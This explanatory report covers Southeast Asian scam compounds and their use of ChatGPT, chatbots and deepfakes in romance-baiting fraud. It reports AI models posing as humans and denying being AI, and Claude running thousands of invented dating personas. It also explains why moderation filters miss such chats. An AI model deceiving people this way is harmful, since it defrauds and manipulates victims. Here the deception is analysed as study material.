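# How Southeast Asian scam compounds use AI and deepfakes, and what the losses are

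## What scam compounds are and how their fraud works

A scam compound is a guarded site where one or more criminal companies run online fraud, often with workers held by force or debt. Most known compounds are in Cambodia, Myanmar and Laos, where they multiplied during the COVID-19 pandemic. In their best-known fraud, which takes weeks, a worker builds an emotional bond with a stranger through daily messages, then steers that person into a fake investment. This is commonly called "pig butchering", from the Chinese *shazhupan*, though some researchers prefer "romance-baiting" because the older name degrades the victims. Compounds also run fake gambling sites, impersonation scams and online extortion. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) calls all of this cyber-enabled fraud. Victims lose tens of billions of dollars a year by most estimates, and operators now use artificial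 intelligence in parts of the work.

### The sites

*Transnational Crime in Southeast Asia* (United States Institute of Peace, 2024) defines a scam compound as one or more structures built for high-tech fraud that house a large number of people working on scams. The definition is deliberately loose because the sites vary widely. Some operations fill a single apartment, while survivors told the UN Human Rights Office of walled towns, some larger than 500 acres, with their own supermarkets, salons and casinos (OHCHR, *A Wicked Problem*, 2026).

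*Compound Crime* (Amerhauser and Thill, 2025) describes the usual compound, based on visits and interviews by 14 researchers. Walls, barbed wire and armed guards surround the buildings, and the cameras face inward because the security is mainly there to keep workers from leaving. Workers sleep in crowded dormitories and sit at rows of computers for 12 hours a day or more, sometimes at night to match their targets' waking hours. Managers use rooms with blacked-out windows to punish workers who miss their quotas. Workers lose much of what they earn to on-site shops and clinics, where a single painkiller can cost $50.

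The people who run a compound often act mainly as landlords, supplying offices, food and lodging to several fraud companies at once and arranging protection from local authorities, according to insiders cited in *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025). The paper identifies more than 500 suspected sites in Cambodia, Myanmar, Laos and the Philippines. Many are in border areas, such as Poipet, Bavet and O'Smach in Cambodia and the strip around Myawaddy in Myanmar, across the river from Thailand. Others are in cities, including Phnom Penh and Sihanoukville. In Laos, the business is centred on the Golden Triangle Special Economic Zone in the northwest. OHCHR puts 74% of all scam compounds in the Mekong region, citing satellite imagery and reports from the ground.

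### From casinos to fraud

The industry grew out of gambling. China bans nearly all gambling, so operators built casinos just outside the country and aimed them at Chinese customers. Cambodia had 57 casinos in 2014 and 150 in 2019, according to OHCHR's *Online Scam Operations and Trafficking into Forced Criminality in Southeast Asia* (2023). Special economic zones, where a state offers investors lighter taxes and rules, also sheltered the operators. Police have only restricted access to the Golden Triangle zone. From 2006, Myanmar's army also let ethnic militias that joined its border guard force run their own zones and conduct any illicit business there.

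Online casinos came later and needed large marketing teams. These teams befriended potential gamblers on WeChat and similar apps, sometimes by appealing to their emotional needs, and persuaded them to move money abroad. Romance-baiting requires much the same skills. The first reported cases were in China in 2018.

During the pandemic, China closed its borders and called its travellers home, so casino operators lost both their guests and their Chinese-speaking staff. From late 2020 they converted vacant casinos and hotels in Cambodia into fortified scam sites. The United States Institute of Peace found that by mid-2021 a very large scam industry was running there under official protection. In Myanmar, the elected government spent 2020 trying to close the gambling centres on the Thai border, but the military coup of February 2021 ended that effort. By mid-2023 Myanmar had more than 30 scam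 enclaves along the Thai border and nearly 100 along the Chinese border.

### Who works in them, and how many

Once operators lost their supply of Chinese labour and began targeting victims worldwide, they needed people who could write in many languages. Traffickers advertised well-paid technical jobs on social media, put applicants through several rounds of interviews and tests, then sent the successful ones a free plane ticket and had a van meet them at the airport. Many of the people they trafficked had degrees and spoke several languages. Koroleva (2026) reported in *UN Report Details Southeast Asia's Interconnected Criminal Economy* that UNODC has since identified people from at least 80 countries and territories in the region's compounds, and that advertisements have sought speakers of German, Polish, Dutch and Swedish.

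Walls and debt both keep workers from leaving. Companies charge them inflated prices for food and amenities, and one insider interviewed by Gressel and colleagues had paid a fee for breathing sea air. Companies also sell workers to one another. Of 58 survivors interviewed by Amnesty International, 32 had been sold, had seen others sold or had heard managers threaten to sell people. Some people arrive knowing what the job is, but then find that they face the same beatings and cannot leave.

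The widely repeated workforce figure of 300,000 has a thin basis. In August 2023, OHCHR gave figures of at least 120,000 people in Myanmar and at least 100,000 in Cambodia, citing only "Information on file with OHCHR" for both. The study group at the United States Institute of Peace adopted these numbers and added 85,000 for Laos, for a total of 305,000. It based the Laos estimate on at least 50 buildings used for scams around the Golden Triangle zone and on the zone's official population of 120,000, of whom 74,000 came from China and Myanmar. The group judged that most of those 74,000 worked in scams or casinos, and allowed for other foreigners and for sites elsewhere in the country. In February 2026, OHCHR referred to "recent credible estimates" of at least 300,000, citing the study group's calculation and two statements that give only "hundreds of thousands". The UN's 2026 figure therefore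 comes largely from its own 2023 figures, with the study group's estimate for Laos added.

Part of the total is supported by a Chinese state media estimate from August 2023 that at least 100,000 scammers were working in northern and eastern Myanmar. But it is unclear whom the total counts. OHCHR's original numbers referred to people forced to commit fraud, while the study group used them for everyone in the business, willing or not. AsiaOne's *UN says human trafficking into Asian scam centres is surging* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the International Organization for Migration, the UN's migration agency, spoke of "as many as" 300,000 workers and put those trafficked only in the tens of thousands. Official screening does little to clarify how many were forced. Of 6,364 people removed from the Golden Triangle zone between September 2022 and December 2024, the authorities formally recognised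 25 as victims of trafficking. A workforce in the low hundreds of thousands around 2023 is plausible, but the split between captives and volunteers is unknown.

The study group's worldwide total of 500,000 is even less certain. Chinese sources had estimated that more than a million people worked in Southeast Asian online gambling before the pandemic, and the group assumed that at least half of them had switched to scams.

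### How a romance-baiting scam runs

Gressel and colleagues divide the fraud into three stages, which they name Hook, Line and Sinker.

In the Hook, junior workers send bulk messages from dating and social media profiles, often set up with identities bought for $70 to $100 each. A typical opener looks like a message sent to the wrong person, such as one asking "J" whether they are still meeting in five minutes, and a conversation starts when the recipient replies that he is not J. Within the first few exchanges, the worker has to find out the target's name, age, job, city, family background, hobbies, daily schedule and investment experience. The team then decides whether to continue, based on whether the target has money and seems lonely or otherwise easy to manipulate. Dropping poor prospects early keeps the business profitable, because the next stage takes weeks of labour. Workers ask promising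 targets to move to an encrypted app, supposedly for privacy, where the safeguards of the dating site or social network no longer apply.

The Line, the middle stage, lasts weeks or months. The worker writes every day, mirrors the target's interests and plays a character with a consistent past. One survivor from Myawaddy had played a successful woman in her thirties in the beauty industry. The scam company chose that trade because most men would not ask about the details, yet it made the character look financially independent. Much of the text comes from playbooks. A Malaysian survivor recalled copying and pasting scripted dialogue, but also extensive training in how to give a target "emotional value". The worker brings up money gradually, as friendly mentoring from someone who has done well. If the target insists on a video call, the scammers may use a stand-in or a deepfake.

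Once the target trusts the character, the junior worker must hand the conversation to senior staff, who run the Sinker. They have the victim open an account at a genuine cryptocurrency exchange and buy Tether, a digital currency tied to the US dollar. The victim then installs an investment app that the scammers control and transfers the Tether to it. The transfer cannot be reversed, and while the app displays large profits, the money is already moving through a chain of other accounts. Early on, the scammers often let the victim successfully withdraw a small sum, which is probably their most persuasive tactic. They then press for larger deposits. When the victim tries to withdraw a large amount, the app shows a frozen account, a system error or a fee to pay first, and the scammers use each obstacle to get the victim to send more. This continues until the victim runs out of money or gives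 up. Losses often reach tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars.

Most people in scam compounds work on the first two stages of the fraud, the Hook and the Line, and spend their days typing. Gressel and colleagues mapped one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, using floor plans that survivors had sketched and staffing data that personnel staff confirmed. In that division, 87% of the staff worked on these two stages, and the other 13% handled the Sinker, management, money laundering and technical systems. The researchers apply the 87% figure to scam labour in general. A single division is weak support for that, but their other interviews also indicate that junior workers always do the first two stages.

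### Buying instead of building

A fraud company can buy most of what it needs. One survivor from Sihanoukville had heard from his team leader that a copy of a fake investment site, including its source code, cost a little over $200 on the Chinese shopping site Taobao. Vendors sell more specialised tools, data and money laundering services to fraud operators through underground marketplaces, which are groups or channels mostly on Telegram. The United States Institute of Peace described one such group, run by a company tied to a militia in Myanmar's Kokang region. It had more than 100,000 members and over 200,000 posts a week about laundering money, and it kept operating after rival forces defeated the militia in January 2024. UNODC (2025) listed stolen data, malware, AI and deepfake tools among the goods sold in these markets, and traffickers have also used online platforms to sell workers.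 According to Koroleva, Delphine Schantz, who heads UNODC's regional office, compared this arrangement to corporate franchising because separate groups use the same networks for laundering, trafficking and data. A newcomer can therefore start with little technical skill, and a company that loses its building can keep most of its suppliers.

### What crackdowns have done

Scam companies have faced repeated crackdowns. In late 2023 China arrested militia leaders from the Myanmar borderlands and did not intervene when armed groups under its influence attacked Kokang. Many operations moved south to the Thai border, or to Cambodia and Laos. In February 2025, after Thailand began cutting power, fuel and internet to compounds across its border, some 7,000 people came out of them in little more than two weeks. That October the United States and Britain sanctioned the network around Prince Holding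 Group, a Cambodian conglomerate, and US authorities moved to seize 127,000 bitcoins worth about $14 billion. Cambodia later arrested and deported the group's founder, Chen Zhi.

The pressure has scattered the industry more than it has shrunk it. Some operations can move within 24 hours, experts told OHCHR, and Amerhauser and Thill judged that several raids were staged for show and that the scammers returned afterwards. Corruption also helps the operations survive. Gil's *Deepfakes, voice cloning and weaponised AI*, written for UN News, reports that investigators at a raided centre in Manila, a few hundred metres from government offices, found a logbook of the politicians and police officers whom the bosses had entertained. Researchers and police have since found centres run with forced labour in the United Arab Emirates, Montenegro, Peru and Namibia, and UNODC has described a wider spread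 into Africa, South Asia and the Pacific islands. Within Cambodia, companies have moved into villas and other small properties, where police have more trouble finding them. In July 2026, the UNODC analyst Seong Jae Shin said of the big centres, "They were destroyed, but none of the operations stopped," according to the Associated Press's *U.N. reports Southeast Asia's criminal networks are using tech* (2026).

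### Who investigates, and what they can see

The industry is hard to observe because it moves so easily, and each group of investigators sees a different part of it. UNODC has published the longest series of reports: a policy brief on trafficking into scam centres in September 2023, an analysis of casinos and underground banking in January 2024, a study of new technology and criminal markets in October 2024, *Inflection Point* in April 2025 and *An Interconnected Criminal Ecosystem* in July 2026. For the October 2024 study, UNODC (2024) examined indictments, case records and court filings, collected data with national authorities, and mapped thousands of online groups that trade in illicit services. These sources give good evidence of what police have caught and what vendors offer, but an advertisement for a deepfake tool does not prove that anyone has bought or used it.

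The United States Institute of Peace, which is funded by the US Congress, convened nine experts, including a former ambassador and a California prosecutor, between October 2023 and February 2024. They combined country research with press, UN and Chinese sources, and their totals are informed judgements.

Fieldwork gives the closest view of daily practice. Between 2022 and 2025, Gressel and colleagues spoke with 115 junior workers, mostly trafficking survivors, and 30 more senior people, including team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists. For safety, they took notes instead of recording the conversations. They found many of the interviewees through aid groups and survivor networks, so the sample leans towards people who got out, and survivors can describe only the places and years they knew.

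Chainalysis, a company that analyses cryptocurrency transactions, adds up payments to addresses it has linked to scammers. The ledger is public but doesn't name the account owners. A name usually becomes available only when the money reaches an exchange that checks its customers' identities, and that name may not be the scammer's, because scammers pay other people to use their identities. Payment records also don't show whether the person who persuaded the victim to pay was using AI.

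## Translation, scripts and chatbots

Most people in a scam compound spend their shifts writing messages, so the AI systems that matter most in their daily work are large language models, such as the one behind ChatGPT, which can write, translate and converse. UNODC's *Transnational Organized Crime and the Convergence of Cyber-Enabled Fraud, Underground Banking* (2024) describes specialist suppliers of "AI-driven solutions" operating alongside the region's data thieves and money launderers. When the report was released, UNODC analyst John Wojcik called generative AI a "force multiplier" that had given groups without technical skills access to more profitable methods. Evidence of how workers use these tools comes mainly from people who have worked inside the compounds and from AI companies that have traced and banned scam accounts.

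### At the worker's desk

Gressel and colleagues added questions about AI to their interviews in late 2024. All 34 insiders they interviewed from then on said ChatGPT was part of their daily work. Managers had strictly forbidden Chinese models because they feared government surveillance.

Workers typically copied text into ChatGPT and pasted the result back into the chat. They used it to translate messages for targets who spoke languages as varied as Arabic and Italian, and to rewrite clumsy drafts to sound like, for example, an upper-class professional. They also pasted in a target's latest messages, or the whole conversation, and had ChatGPT draft the reply. Gressel and colleagues classed these uses as routine, meaning that at least 75% of the 34 reported them. Fewer than 35% described more ambitious experiments, such as generating many versions of the "wrong number" opener or using a model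 to help one worker answer several targets at once.

The interviews show that daily use of ChatGPT was common in the operations these 34 people knew, but they can't be used to estimate a rate for the whole industry. If the 34 were a random sample, their unanimity would imply that at least about nine in ten scam workers used ChatGPT. But they were found through aid groups and personal contacts. People found this way often know one another, and several may have worked for the same company. Aid groups probably also meet more trafficked foreigners than willing recruits, and trafficked foreigners are more likely to need help writing in a foreign language. Chinese-speaking staff who joined by choice and defraud people in China may work quite differently.

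Insurance Journal's *ChatGPT Was Used ‘to Help Scammers Do Their Thing’* (2025) quotes Okindo, another former worker, who called ChatGPT the AI tool that scammers used most. He posed as a wealthy investor and approached dozens of real estate agents a week. His bosses wanted at least two agents a day to deposit money for fake investments.

The accounts that OpenAI has banned were used mostly for translation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) describes a romance-baiting operation that apparently ran from Cambodia. Its staff used ChatGPT to write comments on social media posts by men over 40, many of them in medical jobs, and often chose posts about golf. More often, they used it to translate private conversations between Chinese and Japanese or English. Sometimes they asked for a reply in the voice of a flirty young woman, and specified her education, job, hobbies and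 dabbling in online investment.

A fake-job scam, in which victims pay fees to unlock wages they have supposedly earned, worked the same way. According to OpenAI's *Operation “Wrong Number”* (2025), the operators worked in Chinese while their targets wrote in English, Spanish, Swahili, Kinyarwanda, German or Haitian Creole. The operators used ChatGPT to write the opening text message, but apparently not the introductions that followed on WhatsApp and Telegram. Those were the same for every target, so a fixed script was enough.

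Translation lets a scam company target people whose languages its workers don't speak. *Four days to make victims fall in love* (2026), an Associated Press investigation carried by ABC News, describes how traffickers took Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, a Malayalam speaker from southern India, to a compound in Myanmar, where he had to pose as a 28-year-old Singaporean woman called Ella. Records he smuggled out show some 50,000 targets in one month, or more than 1,600 a day, in at least 17 countries. They included a sheep farmer in Kyrgyzstan and a port officer in Argentina. Koorimannil said he chatted with more than 100 people on a typical shift, so most of the 50,000 probably received little more than an opening message.

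### Software built around the models

Koorimannil's software had the AI models built in, so he did not have to copy and paste. C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit that investigates security threats, worked with the Associated Press to examine two sets of such tools that scammers in Myanmar and the Philippines had used. The tools' makers advertised them as help for Chinese businesses expanding abroad.

In *Deceptive by Design*, Di Girolamo (2026) found that one of them, KT Smart Translation, works inside 14 social media and messaging platforms and covers more than 100 languages, using services that include Google Translate and ChatGPT. Supervisors can have any stored chat translated into Chinese. The software also has a role-play chatbot that runs on GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. A worker can give it information about a profession, and it suggests replies that fit. Such a tool could let workers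 play a wider range of characters. The Myawaddy survivor who played a woman in the beauty industry, for example, might have passed for an engineer.

The other set, sold as 007TG, included a program that generates automatic replies and shows whether a colleague has already approached the same target. It also tracks emotional shifts in the target's messages, which managers could use to see which workers are winning people over. Di Girolamo worked largely from code, websites and marketing material, so he could establish what the software could do but not how often anyone used each function. Because of encryption, he also could not determine which models the reply program ran on. 007TG closed in December 2025 and blamed hackers.

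Anthropic (2025) reported on a Telegram bot that its sellers marketed for romance scams and that had more than 10,000 monthly users. The bot has no known link to a compound. It gave access to several models and promoted Anthropic's own, Claude, for its emotional intelligence. The related channels were mostly in Chinese, but Anthropic did not establish where the users were.

Managers use language models too. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes a scam centre, very probably in Myanmar, whose staff used ChatGPT to organise schedules, allocate desks and dormitory places, and manage the accounts. A network that OpenAI banned in 2026, and traced to the area around Poipet, used ChatGPT to make social media adverts for "chatter" jobs that came with flights, meals and visas. Members of the network also used it to record workers' fines, salary deductions and the debts that keep them in the compound,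 according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), and some of their conversations mentioned escape attempts.

It is harder to tell how much AI improves the fraud. OpenAI concluded in October 2025 that most scammers had fitted AI into their existing playbooks. In the golf case, some conversations ended with the target calling out the scam, and some of the public comments drew no response. OpenAI also estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it to run them. This is only weakly reassuring because the estimate counts uses, and a scammer can send one generated message to hundreds of people. OpenAI also has a stake in the result and sees only activity on its own products.

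### A chatbot against human partners

In all of these uses, a worker still takes part in the conversation. To replace the worker, a model would have to win a stranger's trust by itself over many days. Gressel and colleagues tested experimentally whether a model could do this.

The researchers told volunteers the study was about how people form relationships online. Each volunteer was to text two partners on WhatsApp for at least 15 minutes each per day for seven days. One partner was a person, and the other was a program, built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, that posed as a person. Both followed a seven-day plan based on scam playbooks and victims' chats but kept the conversation platonic. On the last day, each partner tried to persuade the volunteer to install a harmless app.

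The 22 people who finished gave the AI partner higher overall trust scores than the human partner (p = 0.007). The AI's lead was clearest on emotional trust, while its lead on reliability was small enough to be chance. Participants sent the AI 70% to 80% of all their messages, and one described its company as "almost addictive". 46% installed the app the AI suggested, compared with 18% for the human partner.

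With 22 participants, those percentages mean that about ten people followed the AI's suggestion and four followed the human's. Because everyone dealt with both partners, the strength of that result depends on how many people installed both apps. In an exact test, the difference is significant at the usual 5% level only if all four who followed the human's suggestion also followed the AI's. The human partner also recommended a puzzle app and the AI a productivity app, so some people may have wanted one app more than the other.

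The human partners were also weak competition for the AI. They were recruited from a university, had six hours of training and did the chatting as part of their normal work duties. A compound worker may have months of practice and faces a beating for missing a quota. Gressel and colleagues accept that real scammers would probably do better, in which case the AI's advantage over them would be smaller than it was in the experiment.

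Of the 32 people who enrolled, 10 dropped out, which the paper attributes to lack of time or interest. Each stopped chatting with both partners, so the withdrawals do not necessarily favour the AI, but they do mean that the results come from people who were happy to keep chatting, and most of their chatting was with the AI. Participants had also agreed in advance to talk every day, whereas a real target can ignore the first message. Nobody asked them for money, and installing a free app is a much smaller favour than sending one's savings to an investment site.

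Other features of the study may have put the AI at a disadvantage. Most participants had university degrees and were probably more comfortable online than many victims, and both models are now several generations old. The trust result is therefore believable, but it shows only that in 2025 a chatbot could pass as a person for a week among people who had no reason to suspect one. Some participants grew suspicious, but nearly all of them decided that their partner was human.

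When the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified which. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight. It could also mean that people can notice the signs if they know to look, in which case warning the public that a new online friend may be a chatbot could help.

### Why content filters miss it

Gressel and colleagues tested moderation tools from OpenAI, Google and Meta, which scan text for harmful content, on 250 week-long romance-baiting conversations and reported a detection rate of 0%. Meta's tool flagged 97.6% of a set of tax scams. The researchers say this is because tax scammers make urgent threats, while romance-baiters send friendly messages that each look harmless. In a separate test, models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic playing a human character never disclosed that they were AI when asked.

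The figure of zero excludes flags raised for the wrong reasons. OpenAI's tool flagged 18.8% of the romance-baiting conversations, but the researchers counted every flag as a false alarm. For example, the tool flagged an affectionate remark about someone's awkwardness as harassment. The researchers used a model to write the conversations because they could not ethically send real ones to outside companies. The conversations ended before the scammer asked for money, and requests for deposits and fees might have been easier to catch.

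Companies can also look beyond single messages. OpenAI's investigation of the Poipet network began with a lead from WhatsApp. In another Cambodian operation, described in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), users asked ChatGPT for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer". Gressel and colleagues recommend tools that follow a whole conversation and look for patterns such as rapid intimacy followed by talk of investment. They have not tested such a tool, which would have to distinguish scammers from genuine users who become intimate quickly and discuss money.

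### How close full automation is

None of the insiders Gressel and colleagues interviewed described a scam in which AI handled every stage, or even the whole trust-building stage. The main reason they gave was that trafficked workers were still cheaper than paying an AI company for every message a model processed.

The paper gives no prices for models or captive workers, so it's impossible to say how much more the models cost. The gap has probably narrowed since, because the price of model access was already falling when Gressel and colleagues wrote. If that price halved every year, a model that cost four times as much as a captive worker would cost the same after two years. Captive workers also cost money, because compounds have to house, feed and guard them and pay for official protection.

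By 2026 at least one Cambodian operation had automated part of the work. It placed social media adverts for an escort and dating service aimed at Indonesian men, and anyone who clicked reached a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist. The bot asked what kind of woman and relationship the man wanted, then sent him to Telegram, where workers continued the conversation using ChatGPT and some further automation. A "mentor", also helped by ChatGPT, then pressed him to pay for a series of tasks. The scammers' messages suggest that they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking in thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not confirm this. It called the mix of chatbot and manual work unusual.

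Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a much larger system outside the compounds, run by an app studio in China. The studio had more than 20 dating apps and told users that everyone on them was real. Over two weeks in April 2026, Claude operated more than 4,700 invented people, who exchanged about 2.36 million messages with at least 25,000 users. That is an average of up to 94 messages per user, and no worker typed for these characters. Anthropic also found that the deception was not visible in any single exchange, which supports Gressel and colleagues' explanation of why filters fail.

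A model can now carry on emotional conversations with thousands of people at once, at a price that at least one business, an app studio, was willing to pay. But the studio charged its users for messages as they went along. A romance-baiting company has to pay for weeks of conversation before it earns anything, and most of its targets never send money, so the cost of each message matters more to it than to the studio.

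Gressel and colleagues consider full automation inevitable, because companies will copy any competitor that cuts its costs and because raids make it risky to keep a building full of workers. The timing is much less clear. In 2026 the Poipet network was still advertising for chatters. ABC News reports that satellite images analysed by the anti-trafficking group International Justice Mission show at least 25 new compounds in Myanmar since the crackdown of late 2025. Few people would build these if they expected to need no workers soon. Raids may also be a weaker incentive to automate than Gressel and colleagues assume, since some operations can move within a day.

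Over the next few years, the shift to automation seems more likely to be gradual than sudden. Models would handle the first contact and more of the daily chat, each remaining worker would deal with more targets, and people would keep the tasks where mistakes are expensive. Insiders consistently told Gressel and colleagues that the final stage, when the victim pays, was too important to automate. Even in the app studio's apps, about a quarter of the profiles belonged to real gig workers, whom the studio needed mainly for social media follows and for live video calls, which Claude could not make.

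## Face-swaps, cloned voices and the people behind them

A target who has exchanged messages with someone for two weeks may reasonably ask for a video call. This is a problem for a romance-baiting company, because the person typing is often the wrong age or sex for the part. Koorimannil, for example, could not have appeared on camera as Ella, the young Singaporean woman he played. A text chatbot cannot take a video call either. Gressel and colleagues banned voice notes, calls and video from their week-long experiment, so volunteers could not test their partners this way.

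The company can hire someone who looks the part to take the call, or use software to put another face over the worker's own. The choice depends partly on the profile photos. A hired woman whose photos are on the profile can show her own face. If the company stole the photos or generated them with AI, it has to change the caller's face to match.

### How a live face-swap works

A live face-swap alters a video call one frame at a time while someone performs in front of the camera. In each frame, the software finds the face and maps landmarks, such as the corners of the eyes and the outline of the lips, to work out the angle of the head and the expression. It then renders the other face over the real one with the same angle and expression, and sends the result to the calling app in place of the camera picture. At 30 frames a second, it has about 33 milliseconds per frame. A slow computer will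 drop frames or delay the picture. Voice-changing software alters the sound in a similar way, and the sound has to stay in sync with the lips.

A face-swap is most likely to fail when the software can't detect the face's landmarks. Turning sideways hides half of them, and a hand passing in front of the face covers others. The software then has to estimate where they are, and the false face may blur, slip or briefly vanish. Hong Kong police therefore advised people to ask a caller to turn their head up, down, left and right, according to the Hong Kong Government's *LCQ9* (2024), a written answer to a legislator. Newer software may cope better with this test, and scammers can keep calls short and blame flaws on a bad connection. The police also suggested testing the caller through conversation. That could expose someone posing as a relative, but it helps less in romance-baiting, where the target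 has only known the invented character.

### What vendors offer and what scammers use

UNODC's October 2024 study identified more than ten vendors selling deepfake software to fraud groups in Southeast Asia, mainly through underground marketplaces. The vendors advertised one-click face-swaps and high-resolution output. Some offered same-day, on-site installation in several countries, which suggests they expected customers with offices full of computers. More recently, vendors had added voice-changing, and some also sold custom chatbots.

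UNODC took the marketplaces as evidence of "widespread advertisement and deployment" of AI tools. But it noted in a footnote to the same report that there were signs groups in the region still preferred human models for investment, romance and impersonation scams, because the live deepfake software on offer had "significant inadequacies". The footnote is probably a better guide than the marketplaces to what scammers were using at the time, since vendors have an obvious reason to exaggerate. However, UNODC did not explain where the information came from, and it expected the software's problems to be solved soon.

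Insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards gave a different account. Gressel and colleagues classed synthetic media as routine, meaning that at least 26 of the 34 insiders reported it, and gave brief "verification" calls with a face-swap as an example. The category also includes keeping a character's appearance consistent across platforms, so fewer than 26 may have described face-swapped calls. They also describe video calls as rare. Both findings can be true if many companies keep a face-swap ready but most conversations never reach a call.

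Between UNODC's research and these interviews, the software may have become good enough for a short call. UNODC and the interviewees may also have known about different companies. Some companies had their own staff build deepfake tools, so a count of vendors would miss some deepfake use.

### People hired to make the calls

In late 2026, scammers were still recruiting people to appear on camera. Le (2026), in *Cambodia's Scam Crackdown Has Failed to Stop the Industry's Global Spread*, describes a Telegram advert from that October for a modelling job in Pakistan. The shift ran from 9 p.m. to 9 a.m., which is noon to midnight in New York, and the pay was $4,000 to $5,000 a month. The recruiter also wanted a "real model" of any nationality in Vietnam, to target "European love stories", and a South Asian model to work in Malaysia. Moses Ngeth, a Cambodian security analyst who has examined 4,991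 Telegram job adverts from 2023 to 2026, told Le that these details are typical of adverts seeking people, usually attractive women, to make video calls in romance scams.

These adverts are better evidence of what scammers want than the software adverts are, because the scammers themselves are the ones hiring. The advertised pay is also striking next to the cost of starting a 15-person scam operation in Vietnam, which Ngo Minh Hieu, a Vietnamese anti-scam investigator, estimated at less than $4,000. A company that really pays a model the advertised amount every month must think she does something that cheap software can't. But recruiters in this industry often lie about pay, so the figure may be bait.

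A live face-swap needs someone to perform under the false face, so scammers who seek models may still be using face-swaps. "Real model" may mean someone who shows her own face, although Le does not say so.

Scammers who work alone can rent a model instead of employing one. Frank on Fraud's *Scam Models For Solo Pig Butchering Operators Available*, a post on a blog about the fraud industry, describes a Telegram advert offering Asian and European women who worked in English, Russian or Turkish. For a monthly subscription, the seller also provided voice recordings and video shoots. The same blog's *Beautiful Scammers For Hire. Will Travel Too* argues that a hired model who has dinner with the victim is far more convincing than a "glitchy, cheap fake video call".

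### Deepfakes against identity checks

Scam companies also use face-swaps to try to open the accounts they need to move money. Many banks and cryptocurrency exchanges verify new customers remotely by comparing an identity document with a live image of the applicant's face. A fraudster with a stolen document can try to pass this check with a face-swap that matches the document's photo. UNODC lists this among the uses of AI it found in the region's underground markets.

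UNODC also described phone malware that steals facial-recognition data and identity documents. Researchers suspect that its makers added these features because many banks in the region had tightened their checks. ChongLuaDao, a Vietnamese anti-scam group, found signs that fraud groups were using this family of malware from internet addresses in Cambodia and Laos. These findings do not show how many accounts the groups opened with the stolen data, and an internet address alone does not identify a compound.

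Hong Kong's first detected face-swap case also involved identity checks. Between September 2022 and July 2023, a local group allegedly used stolen identities and a face-swapping program to apply for online loans, according to the Hong Kong Government. The case involved HK$200,000, or about US$26,000, and police arrested nine people. The government's account does not connect the group to a compound. Scam companies already pay real people to lend their identities, so they may often not need deepfakes.

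### The 600% and 1,530% figures

UNODC announced that "mentions of deepfake-related content" on the online platforms it monitored rose by more than 600% in the first half of 2024. This is the most quoted number about deepfakes and the region's scams, and some press accounts have presented it as a surge in deepfake content itself. The underlying chart, whose caption covers February to July 2024, counts deepfake keywords in selected Telegram marketplaces and forums, not fraud cases, victims or money lost.

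The number of mentions was also small. A 600% increase is a sevenfold rise, and the chart's scale stops at 2,000 mentions, so the count must have started below 300. By comparison, the militia-linked laundering group described by the United States Institute of Peace had more than 200,000 posts a week. A mention could be a vendor reposting an old advert, a question from a buyer or a complaint that the software doesn't work. The rise is reasonable evidence that sellers were promoting deepfakes more heavily, but not of how many scammers bought them.

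UNODC supported its finding with a separate count by the company Point Predictive, which searched more than 10 million messages from 25 Telegram fraud forums. Mentions of related keywords passed 37,000 in March 2024, a tenfold rise from the previous month. Such a sudden rise looks more like a burst of advertising than a change in how scammers work.

The other popular figure is a 1,530% rise in the Asia-Pacific region between 2022 and 2023. It comes from Sumsub, which sells identity checks, and UNODC cited it as evidence that deepfake-related crimes were increasing. Sumsub is well placed to see people trying to open accounts with false faces, but much less likely to see a face-swapped WhatsApp call between a scammer and a target.

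The percentage also doesn't show how many cases there were. A rise from 10 cases to 163 is 1,530%, and so is a rise from 10,000 to 163,000. Sumsub's count could have grown because the company gained customers or improved its detection during the year, even if fraudsters had changed nothing. Sumsub also has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells to businesses that worry about deepfakes.

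Police counts are far lower. In June 2024 a Hong Kong legislator asked about a study that had reportedly found a tenfold rise in deepfake scams in the city in the first quarter of that year. The Hong Kong Government replied that police had kept separate statistics since 2023 and had received three cases by the end of May 2024. Police had also identified 21 deepfake clips impersonating officials or celebrities, but nobody had reported losing money as a direct result. Between January and May 2026, police recorded no deepfake scams among 11,565 technology crimes, according to the Hong Kong Legislative Council's *Work Related to Safeguarding Information Security* (2026).

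The true number is probably higher than the police figures. A victim who never realises that the face on a call was fake will report an ordinary investment fraud, and police may have no recording to examine. The zero for 2026 therefore doesn't contradict insiders' accounts of face-swapped calls. But police records don't support the large growth rates, even in a city where such cases have attracted a lot of attention.

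### Documented cases

The best-known deepfake fraud in the region began in January 2024, when an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received an email that appeared to come from the chief financial officer (CFO) in London. The employee then joined a video conference with what seemed to be the CFO and other senior managers, though the fraud did not involve a live face-swap. By the time police received a report on 29 January, the company had lost about HK$200 million (US$25.6 million) through 15 transfers, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *Multinational loses HK$200 million to deepfake video conference scam* (2024).

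UNODC called the deepfake in the Arup fraud "real-time". But the Hong Kong Government said police believed the fraudsters had made the video in advance from public clips of the officer, and that there was no interaction during the meeting. The fraudsters ended the meeting on a pretext and sent further payment instructions by instant message. A second company lost nearly HK$4 million in May 2024 after fraudsters apparently played altered footage in a video conference that lasted almost half an hour. Neither UNODC nor the Hong Kong authorities linked the Arup fraud to a scam compound, and the authorities did not link the May case to one either.

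Other fraudsters have impersonated officials. In 2024, police in Lamphun, in northern Thailand, warned that scammers were using a female officer's face and voice in video calls. She ran a popular social media page about leaving accountancy to join the police, which would have given the scammers plenty of material. UNODC attributes the calls to fraud syndicates but does not connect them to a particular compound. It suggests that deepfakes could reduce the need for the actors and fake police stations used in older versions of the scam. *Southeast Asia's scammers' new disguise?* (Beltran, 2026) reports a later case in which a fake prime minister of Singapore appeared on a Zoom call and helped scammers take US$3.8 million from one man. That case has no known link to a compound.

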